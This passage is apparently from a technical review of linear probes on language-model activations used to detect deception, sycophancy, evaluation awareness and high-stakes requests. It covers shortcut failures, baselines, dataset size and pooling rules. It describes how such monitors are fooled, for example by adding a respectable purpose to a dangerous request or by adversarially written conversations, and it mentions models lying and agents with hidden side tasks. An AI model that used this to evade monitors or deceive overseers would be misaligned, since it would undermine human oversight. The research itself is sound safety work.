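The standard probe's failure is more convincing than the paired probe's success. Every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT and no evaluation prompt does, so the paired probe could reach its score by recognising ShareGPT topics. It could also use length, since the MuTual lines are shorter than the other prompts. The labels are debatable too, because a question with four lettered options looks like a test no matter who first asked it, while the first line of a dialogue gives little hint of one. Devbunova claims only that probes trained in the standard way can't isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

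Later, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) added controls for surface cues, and Heidari and colleagues matched their 16 pairs in style, length and topic.

### Compliance mistaken for honesty

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests eight published probes and a chat-adapted version of one of them. Three language models played 15 characters who reject plain facts. Five were real-world types, such as a flat-earther, five were fictional, and five were historical, such as an astronomer who believes the Sun circles the Earth. Each model answered about 100 yes-or-no questions per character, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, giving 8,916 answers after human review. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says.

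In this set the system prompt reveals the label, because only the false answers come with a character. The researchers therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the character's system prompt. They also built three confounder sets, in which a suspected shortcut points to the wrong answer:

- Likelihood (200 answers): the model takes part in a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. By the last round, it is far more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one.
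- Persona belief (200 answers): the system prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the reply open. The true answer contradicts her.
- Compliance (400 answers): the system prompt demands a number in square brackets. Asked for 7 + 6, the true answer is (13) and the false one is [11]. Other examples demand round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't reveal the label.

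A probe that detects truth should have an AUROC near 1 on all three, and one that detects only the shortcut should be near 0. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Characters, different prompts | Characters, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
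| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Short role-plays with a motive to lie or not | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to the follow-up "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| About 130,000 honest and dishonest replies in matched contexts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
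| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Retrained probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Seven of the nine earlier probes score below 0.2 on compliance. The probe with the largest training set scored lowest, at 0.032, because it almost always ranked the rule-breaking true answer as the less honest one. More data of the same kind doesn't remove a shortcut. The only probe with a high score, 0.956, ranks answers backwards on the ordinary character set.

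The retrained probe's training data began with true and false statements in chat format. In those examples the user asks for a fact, so the true statement is also the compliant one, and the data doesn't separate truth from compliance. The researchers therefore added "forced-opposite" questions, in which the system prompt instructs the model to answer "No" to every question and the user asks, for example, whether oxygen has the symbol O. The dataset includes both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. The model assigns the obedient reply more than 99% of the probability, so these examples also reverse the link between truth and likelihood. They make up a third of the training data, so a probe that detected only compliance would get about a third of its training examples wrong.

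Two changes account for most of the improvement over the original statement probe. Reading the marker at the end of the reply instead of the statement's last token raised the AUROC on the characters from 0.628 to 0.900, but left the AUROC on compliance at 0.164. Adding the forced-opposite questions raised the two scores to 0.98 and 1.000 respectively.

The perfect scores for likelihood and compliance aren't surprising, since the new training data reverses exactly those two links. Persona belief is a fairer test, but several earlier probes also scored about 1.000 on it and one scored 0.000. Small test sets built from templates can easily produce extreme scores. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) compared a probe with random directions on 170 claims about famous people. At the last layer, 95% of the random directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91, so a probe could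 score 0.9 there by chance.

The character results are better evidence, and they hold up reasonably well on other models. When both answers followed the same prompt, the retrained probe averaged 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.988 on Gemma 4 31B. It scored much lower on some characters, such as 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books on Gemma 3. There are probably more shortcuts, because none of the three explains why the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder sets but only 0.171 on the characters with the same prompt.

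### What the words alone reveal

The Toronto pairs have matched sentence structures, and the team deleted every pair that named the concept. The words still reveal most of the labels. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the lookup vectors of all the tokens in each text, before any layer had run, and a linear probe on this average detected ambition with 87% accuracy. Writing e₁ to e_N for the lookup vectors, the probe's score is

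w·(e₁ + … + e_N)/N + b = (w·e₁ + … + w·e_N)/N + b

Each product w·e depends only on the token, so the probe in effect gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed ambition score and averages the scores over the text. It can't use word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same score.

Word counting reached 87% on this dataset, and the last-token probe at the final layer reached only five points more, 92%. That leaves little room to show that a probe detects anything deeper than word choice. The labels can still be correct, because words like "aim" and "reach" are part of how people express ambition, and human readers rely on them too. Some of the 87% may also come from the extra instructions in the prompt for positives.

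The Toronto team argues that its probes do more than count words because the last-token probe can track ambition through 32-sentence stories with two ambitious sentences, while a probe on the running average of activations can't. But this comparison puts averaging at a disadvantage, because the average already covers ten unrelated sentences when the first ambitious one arrives. An average of lookup vectors over only the latest sentence would be a fairer baseline.

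A text-only baseline is a classifier that gets the same labelled texts but no activations. It is usually TF-IDF, which counts each word and gives more weight to words that occur in few texts, followed by logistic regression. TF-IDF treats "aim" and "strive" as unrelated, so it complements the lookup-vector average, in which related words have similar vectors and a probe may recognise "strive" after seeing only "aim".

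How well such a baseline does depends on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the baseline reached AUROCs of 0.90–0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaking, where slurs and stock phrases reveal the label, but did worse on sentiment, where negative words can express praise, as in "not bad". In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), the baseline sorted questions into six levels of cognitive complexity with 73% accuracy, compared with 17% by chance. For sycophancy, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports baseline AUROCs of 0.84–0.97, only 0.01–0.08 below those of the activation probes.

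Other probes clearly outperform classifiers that use only the text. McKenzie and colleagues trained a TF-IDF classifier on their synthetic conversations, and it did significantly worse on the evaluation datasets than one of their larger probes. This is reassuring because they matched their training pairs only loosely. *Structured but Silent* (2026) includes 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. On these, probes that predict which capabilities a query requires got all three labels right 60% of the time, compared with 36–39% for text-only classifiers.

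A probe's lead over a text-only classifier can change with the test set. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harmful-request probes on XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.878–0.931 on held-out prompt types, against 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On another dataset, OR-Bench, their lead fell from 0.15–0.20 to 0.03–0.20. They also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Training on XSTest had weakened the probes' reliance on alarming words without removing it.

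If the probe and the baseline score about the same, the probe may be relying on the words, but this test can't confirm or rule that out. A much higher probe score rules out only the shortcuts available to the baseline. For instance, a word count of the answers can't tell whether they followed the system prompt, so a probe could beat that baseline by a wide margin just by detecting compliance.

### Directions that track the surroundings

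A probe can also learn to detect things that tend to appear alongside the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network rather than a language model. For each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", they trained a linear probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then collected images that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing the concept, and used them as the positive examples for a second probe. The second probes still detected the real concept with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the originals.

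The two directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the "sink" and "toilet" probes. Identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0. Images that the researchers generated to activate the "car" probe contained road and vegetation.

The 74% probably overstates the problem. The first probe's outputs determined the second probe's positives, so some similarity between the two probes is expected. A false alarm may also share real features with the concept, as a cow shares legs with a horse. With only 100 training images and far more activation entries, many directions separate the training data perfectly, though language model probes usually have more examples. These explanations account less well for the road and vegetation, and a text probe for ambition could easily respond to mentions of offices and sports grounds in the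 same way.

### Pairs that straddle the split

Contrastive pairs remove many shortcuts, but they can create a new one if one text of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects this mistake in an earlier version of the paper. The probes predicted which of two replies to a request a person had preferred. One probe used the difference between the two replies' activations, and each pair appeared twice, once as preferred minus rejected and once with the sign flipped. A linear probe without a constant gives the two versions opposite scores, so if it has fitted one in training, it also gets the other right in the test. The probe's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 61.5% when Kirin kept both versions of each pair in the same set and fixed a separate error that had cut off some replies.

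The same leak can push accuracy below chance. Another probe in the earlier version labelled single replies, and 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. The partner shared the whole conversation but had the opposite label, so the probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label. It scored 21.75%, which the earlier version presented as evidence about how the model stores preferences. Splitting by pair raised accuracy to 54.9%. Yen found the same effect in a different dataset, where splitting by example raised accuracy from 24% to 56%. The leak should be worse the more closely two texts match, so it should affect minimal pairs more than the loosely matched Toronto pairs.

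Even with the right split, the order of the replies in a pair can become a shortcut. Kirin's larger, nonlinear classifier chose the preferred reply 94.9% of the time when that reply always came first and 19.2% when it always came second. Averaging the classifier's scores over both orders gave 64.7% accuracy.

### Checks, in order

1. Balance the classes and match them on everything easy to measure, including length, layout, topic and source. Where they differ, resample within bins, as Devbunova did for length. Matching can only remove differences that someone has thought to measure.

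2. Cross the most plausible shortcut with the label, so that all four combinations occur in training. Draw each combination from several sources, or the source becomes the next shortcut. The combinations don't need equal shares, since a third was enough in the lie-detector data.

3. Train a text-only baseline on the same texts, along with a rule that uses length alone and a probe on the averaged lookup vectors. Report their scores beside the probe's on every test set. If they are close, rewrite the dataset before drawing conclusions about the model.

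4. Keep both members of a pair, and any rewrites of the same text, in the same split. This applies to the baselines too, so it's best to assign the splits as soon as the texts exist. For probes on single words, *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to vocabulary: if "leg" is in the training set, neither "leg" nor "legs" appears in the test set.

5. Test on a set in which the shortcut points the wrong way, and compare the result with random directions if the set is small. An AUROC far below 0.5 is strong evidence that the probe relies on the shortcut. Adding similar examples to the training data may fix it, but the next test then needs examples of a different kind.

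## How many examples a probe needs, and of how many kinds

Researchers have trained probes on very different amounts of data. Heidari and colleagues computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, Abdelwahab and colleagues trained their ambition probe on about 8,300 texts, and Hollinsworth and colleagues trained deception probes on about 153,000 transcripts. A few dozen examples can be enough, even though a linear probe on Llama-3-8B has 4,097 parameters. The number needed depends mostly on how many forms the concept takes, and on whether examples of one form also help the probe detect the others.

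### An estimate from learning theory

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, made an early attempt to calculate the number. They wanted to know how much data it takes to compare two probes reliably, and they started from a general theorem about classifiers. Suppose someone picks whichever of |F| possible classifiers does best on n random training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy is within

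√(2 ln(2|F|/δ) / n)

of the best that any of the |F| classifiers could achieve. A computer usually stores each weight as one of 2³² possible numbers. For activations with 4,096 entries and δ = 10⁻⁸, Zhu and colleagues concluded that a margin of 0.05 takes about 40,000 examples.

That figure seems to rest on a miscount. The calculation multiplies 2³² by the number of weights, but each weight can vary independently, so the number of possible classifiers is 2³² raised to the power of 4,097. With that count, the same formula gives about 73 million examples. Neither figure is a good guide to how many examples a real probe needs, because the theorem has to hold for any data, however unfavourable. The recommendations also varied widely with the size of the pilot study. For one comparison between two language encoders, pilot studies of five sizes led to recommendations ranging from 158,000 to 4.6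 million training examples.

Test sets need to be large too. When Zhu and colleagues compared probes for verb tense on BERT and on older word vectors, 1,024 test sentences were too few to show reliably that BERT's probe was more accurate. 4,096 test sentences were enough, with a training set enlarged in proportion.

### Learning curves for three concepts

A more direct approach is to train the same probe on more and more data and plot its score, which gives a learning curve. Checkervarty did this on Gemma-3-27B-IT for three concepts. The probes detected whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The tests used 6,462 conversations from 14 distributions, such as medical transcriptions, chatbot conversations and records of an AI agent using tools.

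For each concept, four language models each wrote 600 training conversations from a general prompt, which gave only a definition and an example, and 600 from a detailed prompt, which also described the kinds of conversation in the tests. Checkervarty trained linear probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, with eight random draws for most sample sizes. Probes trained instead on real conversations from the test distributions reached about 0.98 on all three concepts, so a linear probe can detect them. Any lower score from a probe trained on the synthetic conversations therefore reflects a weakness in that data.

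The table gives the average AUROC when DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the data from the detailed prompt.

| Concept | 10 samples | 30 | 80 | 170 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.794 | 0.882 | 0.913 | 0.934 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Harmful replies | 0.651 | 0.850 | 0.888 | 0.908 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Instruction following | 0.585 | 0.653 | 0.724 | 0.801 | 0.899 | 0.932 |

Checkervarty defined the saturation point as the smallest training size after which no further doubling raises the AUROC by more than 0.01. With detailed prompts, the high-stakes probes saturated at 110–170 samples, depending on which model wrote the data, and the harmful-reply probes at 110–350. For instruction following, two of the four curves saturated at 350 and the other two were still rising at 590. Random variation between draws could shift any of these points by about one step, for example from 110 to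 170.

The sample counts exclude each concept's development set, 290 to 1,908 real conversations from the same sources as the tests, which Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training. Someone who has never seen the real traffic won't have such a set. The development sets probably don't explain the differences between concepts, because those differences appeared again when Checkervarty trained probes on real conversations and used synthetic ones to decide when to stop.

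### Level and half-gain size

To compare hundreds of curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the AUROC after training on n samples, L is the score at the bottom of the curve, and U is the level the curve approaches as n grows. The exponent k sets how steeply the curve rises. When n equals m, the denominator is 2 and the probe has made half its total gain, so m is called the half-gain size.

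The median half-gain size, m, was 22 samples for high stakes, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following. Most probes need more samples than this, because half the gain is rarely enough. If k = 1, a probe trained on n samples achieves n/(n + m) of the gain. With 80 samples, that is 78% when m is 22 and 33% when m is 164. Reaching 90% takes 9m samples, or about 200 and 1,480 respectively. If k = 2, the curve is steeper and reaching 90% takes only 3m samples.

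The estimates are rough, and for a third of the curves that rose measurably, the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten. Another 68 curves were flat and so have no half-gain size. Of these, 49 came from instruction-following data on which the probe never got above chance, so the median of 164 leaves out the worst failures.

The concept and the test distribution together explained 42–45% of the variance in the logarithm of m. The model that wrote the data, the model being probed and the prompt together explained less than 10%. For instruction following, however, which model wrote the data mattered about as much as the test distribution. In the table above, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's data gave the best instruction probe at 590 samples, but at 80 samples Llama-3.3-70B's data gave an AUROC 0.08 higher, so it's worth comparing writer models at the dataset size one plans to use.

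If a probe's score is still rising as samples are added, more samples will help. If it has flattened at too low a level, more samples from the same prompt probably won't help, but a better prompt might. Checkervarty had Claude Opus 5 read six of the test sets and write five prompts for each. For one set of dialogues, the resulting probes differed by 0.23 in AUROC at 590 samples. The half-gain size differed by a factor of less than 1.2 among the prompts that stayed close to the test set. In one case, with Llama-3.3-70B and the general prompt, the instruction probe's score fell from 0.778 at 80 samples to 0.712 at 590.

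Training on adversarial data had a limited effect. Checkervarty asked language models to write conversations that would fool the probe, retrained it on the successful ones and repeated this ten times. When the prompts described the tests, this raised the instruction probes' scores by 0.12, but no probe beat the best one trained on ordinary prompted data.

### Why instruction following needs more data

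Checkervarty's tests covered six kinds of instruction following, but four kinds each of high-stakes conversation and harmful reply. Instruction following may have needed more data because there were more kinds to learn. To check, Checkervarty labelled every training sample by kind and trained three probes for each test distribution: one on samples of the matching kind, one on all kinds mixed, and one on everything except the matching kind.

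These probes, together with a transfer test, give three measures of coverage, meaning how well samples of one kind stand in for samples of another:

- R is the number of mixed samples that it takes to match one sample of the right kind. If all kinds are interchangeable, R is 1. If only the right kind helps, R equals the number of kinds.
- G is the share of the mixed set's gain that remains after removing the right kind.
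- T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

| Concept | Training samples | Half-gain size, right kind only | Half-gain size, mixed | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Synthetic | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| High stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | Synthetic | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harmful replies | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
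| Instruction following | Synthetic | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Instruction following | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

(All figures are medians, so R isn't exactly the ratio of the two half-gain sizes beside it.)

A probe needs 7 to 17 samples of the right kind to make half its gain, whichever concept it is learning. Samples of other kinds help more with some concepts than with others. Without any conversations of the right kind, a probe for high stakes still makes 95% of the gain, while a probe for instruction following makes between half and two-thirds. Instruction following also differs from the other two concepts in how many samples a probe needs to make half its gain. Measured on a logarithmic scale, poor coverage accounts for 79% of that difference on synthetic data and 66% on real data.

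This makes sense because a risky heart operation and a tornado warning both involve serious danger, while refusing a harmless question and repeating an earlier answer have little in common except that the user doesn't get what they asked for. A probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusal scored close to chance on all the other ways of failing to follow instructions.

To find out which concepts have this problem, one has to train a probe on one kind of example and test it on another, because comparing directions is not enough. Checkervarty computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind, and these were about equally close to perpendicular for all three concepts. But a direction from one kind of high-stakes conversation also worked on the other kinds, with an AUROC of 0.95.

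### Setting a budget

The transfer test also works for a new concept, and it needs only synthetic data. Suppose someone wants an ambition probe and lists four kinds of text in which ambition occurs: careers, sport, politics and the arts. They generate a few dozen labelled texts of each kind, train a probe on careers, score it on the other three, and do the same for each remaining kind. The typical score is T. With K kinds, Checkervarty estimates R as

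R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

This is a straight line that equals 1 when transfer is perfect (T = 1) and K when transfer is at chance (T = 0.5).

Suppose the half-gain size for a single kind is 12 samples. If T is 0.95, then R ≈ 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.3, so the half-gain size for the mixed set is about 16, and reaching 90% of the gain at k = 1 takes about 140 samples. If T is 0.6, R is 3.4, the half-gain size is about 41, and the same target takes about 370 samples.

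When Checkervarty measured T on real conversations, the rule was accurate to within a factor of two for 12 of 14 test distributions. With T measured on synthetic conversations, it was that accurate for only 8 of 13, and all five misses were underestimates. For instruction following, the rule gave an R of 3.0, but the typical measured value was 6.3. Transfer was higher between synthetic kinds than between real ones (0.80 against 0.59), perhaps because texts from one model resemble each other more than real conversations do.

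Someone relying on synthetic data should therefore use generously more examples than the estimated minimum. A small sample of real conversations would give a better estimate of how many are needed. Retraining the probe on half of the data is an easy way to check afterwards whether there were enough examples. If the probe trained on the full set is clearly better, more data would probably help further.

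The rule gives the number of samples to write, but not which kinds to include. Earlier researchers recommended using a budget for many kinds of data rather than many examples of each, and Checkervarty agrees that including every kind is always worthwhile. Doing so adds little work when a concept has good coverage, and it guards against a mistaken estimate. When coverage is poor, a probe trained without one kind may be unable to detect it.

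### When positive examples are rare

These budgets apply when you can produce as many positives as you need. For rare misbehaviour by a deployed model, there may be only a handful of confirmed cases among thousands of ordinary conversations. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether probes can work with 1 to 10 positives, and whether it is better to use all the available negatives or only as many as there are positives. They used spam emails on Gemma 2 9B, with up to 1,750 negatives, and dishonest replies from the MASK benchmark on Llama 3.3 70B, with up to 340 negatives.

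With so few positives, an ordinary logistic regression could do well in training by classifying everything as negative. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore weighted their linear probes' training errors so that each class counted equally. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, a mistake on one positive counts as much as mistakes on 350 negatives.

The table shows the average change across the five best probe designs when they were trained on all the negatives instead of a balanced set. The text messages are a test of whether probes trained on spam emails also work on another kind of spam.

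| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives help most when positives are very scarce, probably because a few positives and a few negatives differ in many accidental ways. Extra negatives capture more of the variation among ordinary emails, so the probe can rule out many of those differences. They don't capture how ordinary text messages vary, which may be why the advantage disappears on text messages. This also fits Checkervarty's finding that a dozen or so samples help a lot if they are of the right kind.

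Adding generated copies of the real positives can also help, up to a point. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that doubling the number of spam emails this way worked best on average for the five best designs, while tripling worked best on average for all 13. This could explain why their text gives doubling as the best choice and a figure caption gives tripling. For the five best designs, doubling raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Doubling is the safer choice for a new probe, since quality fell at the highest multiples. Linear probes gained moderately from the copies, but a simple comparison with the average positive and negative activation got much worse as more were added.

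The software rejected only exact duplicates, so near duplicates got through. This part of the experiment covered only spam, which is easy to imitate. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that a dangerous model might be the only system that could write new examples of its own misbehaviour, and that people would struggle to check them. Copies of a few known cases are also unlikely to cover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

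### A dataset of 163,016 transcripts

Hollinsworth and colleagues instead built the largest deception dataset they could. FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, which they call families. Each transcript ends with an assistant reply, labelled by whether it contains a statement the assistant should know to be false.

In 19 of the families, which make up 76% of the dataset, an existing conversation continues with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The original answer can be honest or deceptive, and so can the reply to the follow-up, which gives four combinations. The reply "Yes" is true after an honest answer but false after a deceptive one. Nearly a quarter of the dataset has fixed replies like this, which a probe can't classify without using the earlier conversation.

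Five more families contain lies that models told while playing social deception games, bargaining, adopting disreputable personas or giving in to pressure. The remaining four cover cases missing from the other families, such as misreported tool results and very long documents.

The team started with 455,899 generated transcripts and kept only the 208,145 whose labels four language models all agreed with. It then balanced the number of messages and the length of the final reply within each family, so that a probe couldn't use either as a shortcut, and limited each family to 8,000 transcripts. Half of the transcripts in the final dataset contain a falsehood.

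For the audit, Claude Fable 5 relabelled a random sample from every family. The aim was to show with 95% confidence that no family had more than 5% wrong labels, and all but one family met that standard, with the exception missing it narrowly. The resulting error rate of 0.74% reflects agreement between models, and some of that agreement arose because the team revised ambiguous instructions for the filtering models to match how Claude Fable 5 had resolved the same ambiguities. Requiring four unanimous votes probably also removed many borderline cases, which a deployed probe would still have to classify.

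### Why the FIBS curves kept rising

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 3,000 to 152,980 FIBS transcripts and tested them on agents with hidden side tasks in SHADE-Arena. They used three large models and four types of probe, most of them more complex than a linear probe. Average AUROC rose in all 12 combinations of model and probe type when the training set grew from 39,000 transcripts to the full 152,980, and the 95% interval for the increase excluded zero in 9 of them. They conclude that the probes show no clear sign of saturation.

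Much of the apparent conflict between this result and Checkervarty's saturation points of a few hundred samples or fewer comes from how saturation is defined. Going from 39,000 to 152,980 is almost two doublings, and by Checkervarty's threshold of a 0.01 gain per doubling, 10 of the 12 combinations had already saturated. The linear probes gained 0.003, 0.004 and 0.007 on the three models, and only the first gain was clearly above zero.

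Small gains can still matter when the score is already high. An increase from 0.980 to 0.985 means the probe ranks a quarter fewer pairs wrongly. That may justify the expense for a company monitoring millions of agent actions, but probably not for someone who wants a first working probe.

Some of the gains may come from more training rather than from the additional transcripts. Every probe in this experiment saw its training data once, in batches of 32, so its weights were updated about 94 times with 3,000 transcripts and about 4,780 times with 152,980. Checkervarty's probes, by contrast, could go through their data up to 200 times. Repeating the FIBS experiment with the same number of updates at every dataset size would separate the two effects.

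The number of families made little difference. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained 640 probes on one model, varying the number of families while holding the total number of transcripts fixed. Only 16 of 108 comparisons showed a clear gain from more families, and nearly all of those were at 6,000 transcripts. At 39,000 transcripts, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

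Other evidence suggests that a probe suited to one kind of deception works less well on others. Natarajan and colleagues found that the best single probe for all types beat their baseline by 0.032 in AUROC, while choosing the best probe for each type after seeing the results beat it by 0.108. The follow-up questions may explain why variety mattered less in FIBS. Most families end with the assistant answering a question about its own earlier reply, and the SHADE-Arena test adds a similar question after every action: "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The probe therefore reads much the same situation at the end, even when the conversations differ. The 28 families may then amount to only a few kinds in Checkervarty's sense. Training a probe on one family and scoring it on the rest would test this.

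## From the tokens of a text to a single score

A linear probe turns one activation into one number, but a text has many tokens, each with its own activation. The builder must decide which tokens to use, how to combine them, and how to compute the weight vector from the labelled texts. These choices can matter as much as the dataset. On the same activations, one way of computing the weights can give an AUROC of 0.60 and another 0.97.

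### Which tokens the probe reads

A detection mask lists the tokens in each text that a probe may read. It can exclude words that give the label away. Bajwa and Poesio let their probe read only the reply in each deception pair because the system prompt contained such words.

For sycophancy, the probe again reads only the reply, 12 to 14 tokens out of about 85, but for a different reason. Every sycophantic example contains a false claim by the user, while some of the other examples contain a true one. A probe that read the claim could improve its score by distinguishing true claims from false ones, whatever the assistant replied.

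A conversation can become high-stakes at any point, so the high-stakes probe uses every word, whoever wrote it. Bajwa and Poesio left out only the markers the chat format puts around each turn. These markers are the same in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens in a training text, so including them in the average would have roughly halved any difference between the words of the two classes.

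Keeping the markers is sometimes better. A marker at the end of a turn comes after all the turn's words, so attention can gather information about the whole turn there. Reading that marker instead of the last word greatly improved one of the probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. Markers are also easy to find in live traffic. A mask that picks out "the word that answers the question" might work well on templated training data, but applying it to ordinary conversations would require a further rule for finding that word.

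### Pooling rules

The mask leaves N tokens with activations h₁ to h_N. The score of token t, without the constant, is sₜ = w·hₜ. A pooling rule reduces these N scores to one. The table shows the results of the main rules for texts in which one token scores 5 and all the others, including the last, score −1.

| Rule | Score of the text | 4 tokens | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
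| Last token | s_N | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_N) / N | 0.50 | −0.94 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | largest sₜ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest average over T tokens in a row (here T = 4) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Softmax, φ = 5 | a₁s₁ + … + a_N s_N | 2.15 | −0.81 | −1.00 |
| Softmax, φ = 1 | the same | 4.96 | 3.82 | −0.77 |

In softmax pooling, the weight of token t is

aₜ = e^(sₜ/φ) / (e^(s₁/φ) + … + e^(s_N/φ))

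so tokens with high scores count for more. The number φ, called the temperature, sets how much more. As φ falls towards zero the rule turns into the maximum, and as φ grows it turns into the mean.

Attention pooling uses separate vectors to decide how much a token counts and what it indicates:

score = a₁(v·h₁) + … + a_N(v·h_N), with aₜ = e^(q·hₜ) / (e^(q·h₁) + … + e^(q·h_N))

Training fits both q and v. The weights now depend on the activations, so the probe is no longer strictly linear. It is still tiny, with 16,384 parameters for Llama-3.3-70B instead of 8,192.

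McKenzie and colleagues plotted both parts of their attention probe, q and v, for two requests. In one, the words "money" and "launder" scored high on both, and the probe classified the request as high-stakes. In the other, "jammer" scored high on v, but q gave most of the weight to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the request as low-stakes. Someone could presumably exploit this by adding a respectable purpose to a dangerous request.

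With mean pooling, averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the activations and then scoring the average, because w·(h₁ + … + h_N)/N is the average of the scores. With max pooling, the order matters, and papers use the term for both versions. Some researchers take the highest token score, while others take the largest value of each activation entry over all tokens and score the resulting vector, which may not resemble any single token's activation.

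### Which rule works best

McKenzie and colleagues compared all six rules for detecting high stakes, training probes on synthetic texts and testing them on six outside datasets. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, and the differences among them were small. Attention had the highest average on the development data, and softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. Mean pooling was best with small training sets, which makes sense because it has half as many parameters to fit as attention. Last-token pooling did poorly throughout. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means (over 40 tokens) did almost as well as the top three on one set of doctor–patient dialogues, perhaps because single words are enough to identify the stakes there, but that set has only 86 test conversations.

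They attribute this to the fact that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, and only the three best rules take every token into account. That explanation is incomplete, because attention lets the last token's activation reflect the whole conversation too. But the model uses that activation to predict the next token, which may require little information about the stakes.

Bajwa and Poesio found the same ranking for high stakes on a smaller model. On real conversations, logistic regression with mean pooling had an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.755 for attention pooling and 0.69 for the two last-token probes. For sycophancy the ranking reversed, and both mean-pooled probes came last. The sycophantic and candid replies share a template and differ mainly in the final word, which either repeats the user's answer or corrects it. Averaging over a dozen tokens dilutes the effect of that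 word, while a token at the end of the reply reflects it fully. Attention pooling scored close to the last-token probes, and in one example it gave 38% of its weight to the repeated answer.

So the best rule depends on where the evidence is in the text. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this too, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Mean pooling lowered the AUROC by 0.007–0.016 compared with the last token for the truth of short answers. It raised the AUROC by 0.006–0.015 for the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews, where opinions appear throughout, though none of these gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the Toronto data, with texts of one to three sentences, mean pooling also beat the last token at most layers.

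Taking the maximum over tokens lowered performance by up to 0.10 in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. This doesn't show that the maximum is a bad rule, because they computed the direction from last-token activations and then applied it to every token. Activations in the middle of a sentence have a different mean and spread from those at the last token. A probe should use the same pooling rule in training and in use, or researchers should at least test the combination of rules.

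A practical approach is to try several pooling rules on validation data. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) did this in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* for sentences from company reports and news. They used an existing dataset in which three experts had labelled whether each sentence concerned the environment, social issues or corporate governance. The most accurate probe for the environment used the last token, while the most accurate probes for the other two topics used the maximum over tokens. Some of these wins could be luck, since there were four models and three pooling rules to choose from.

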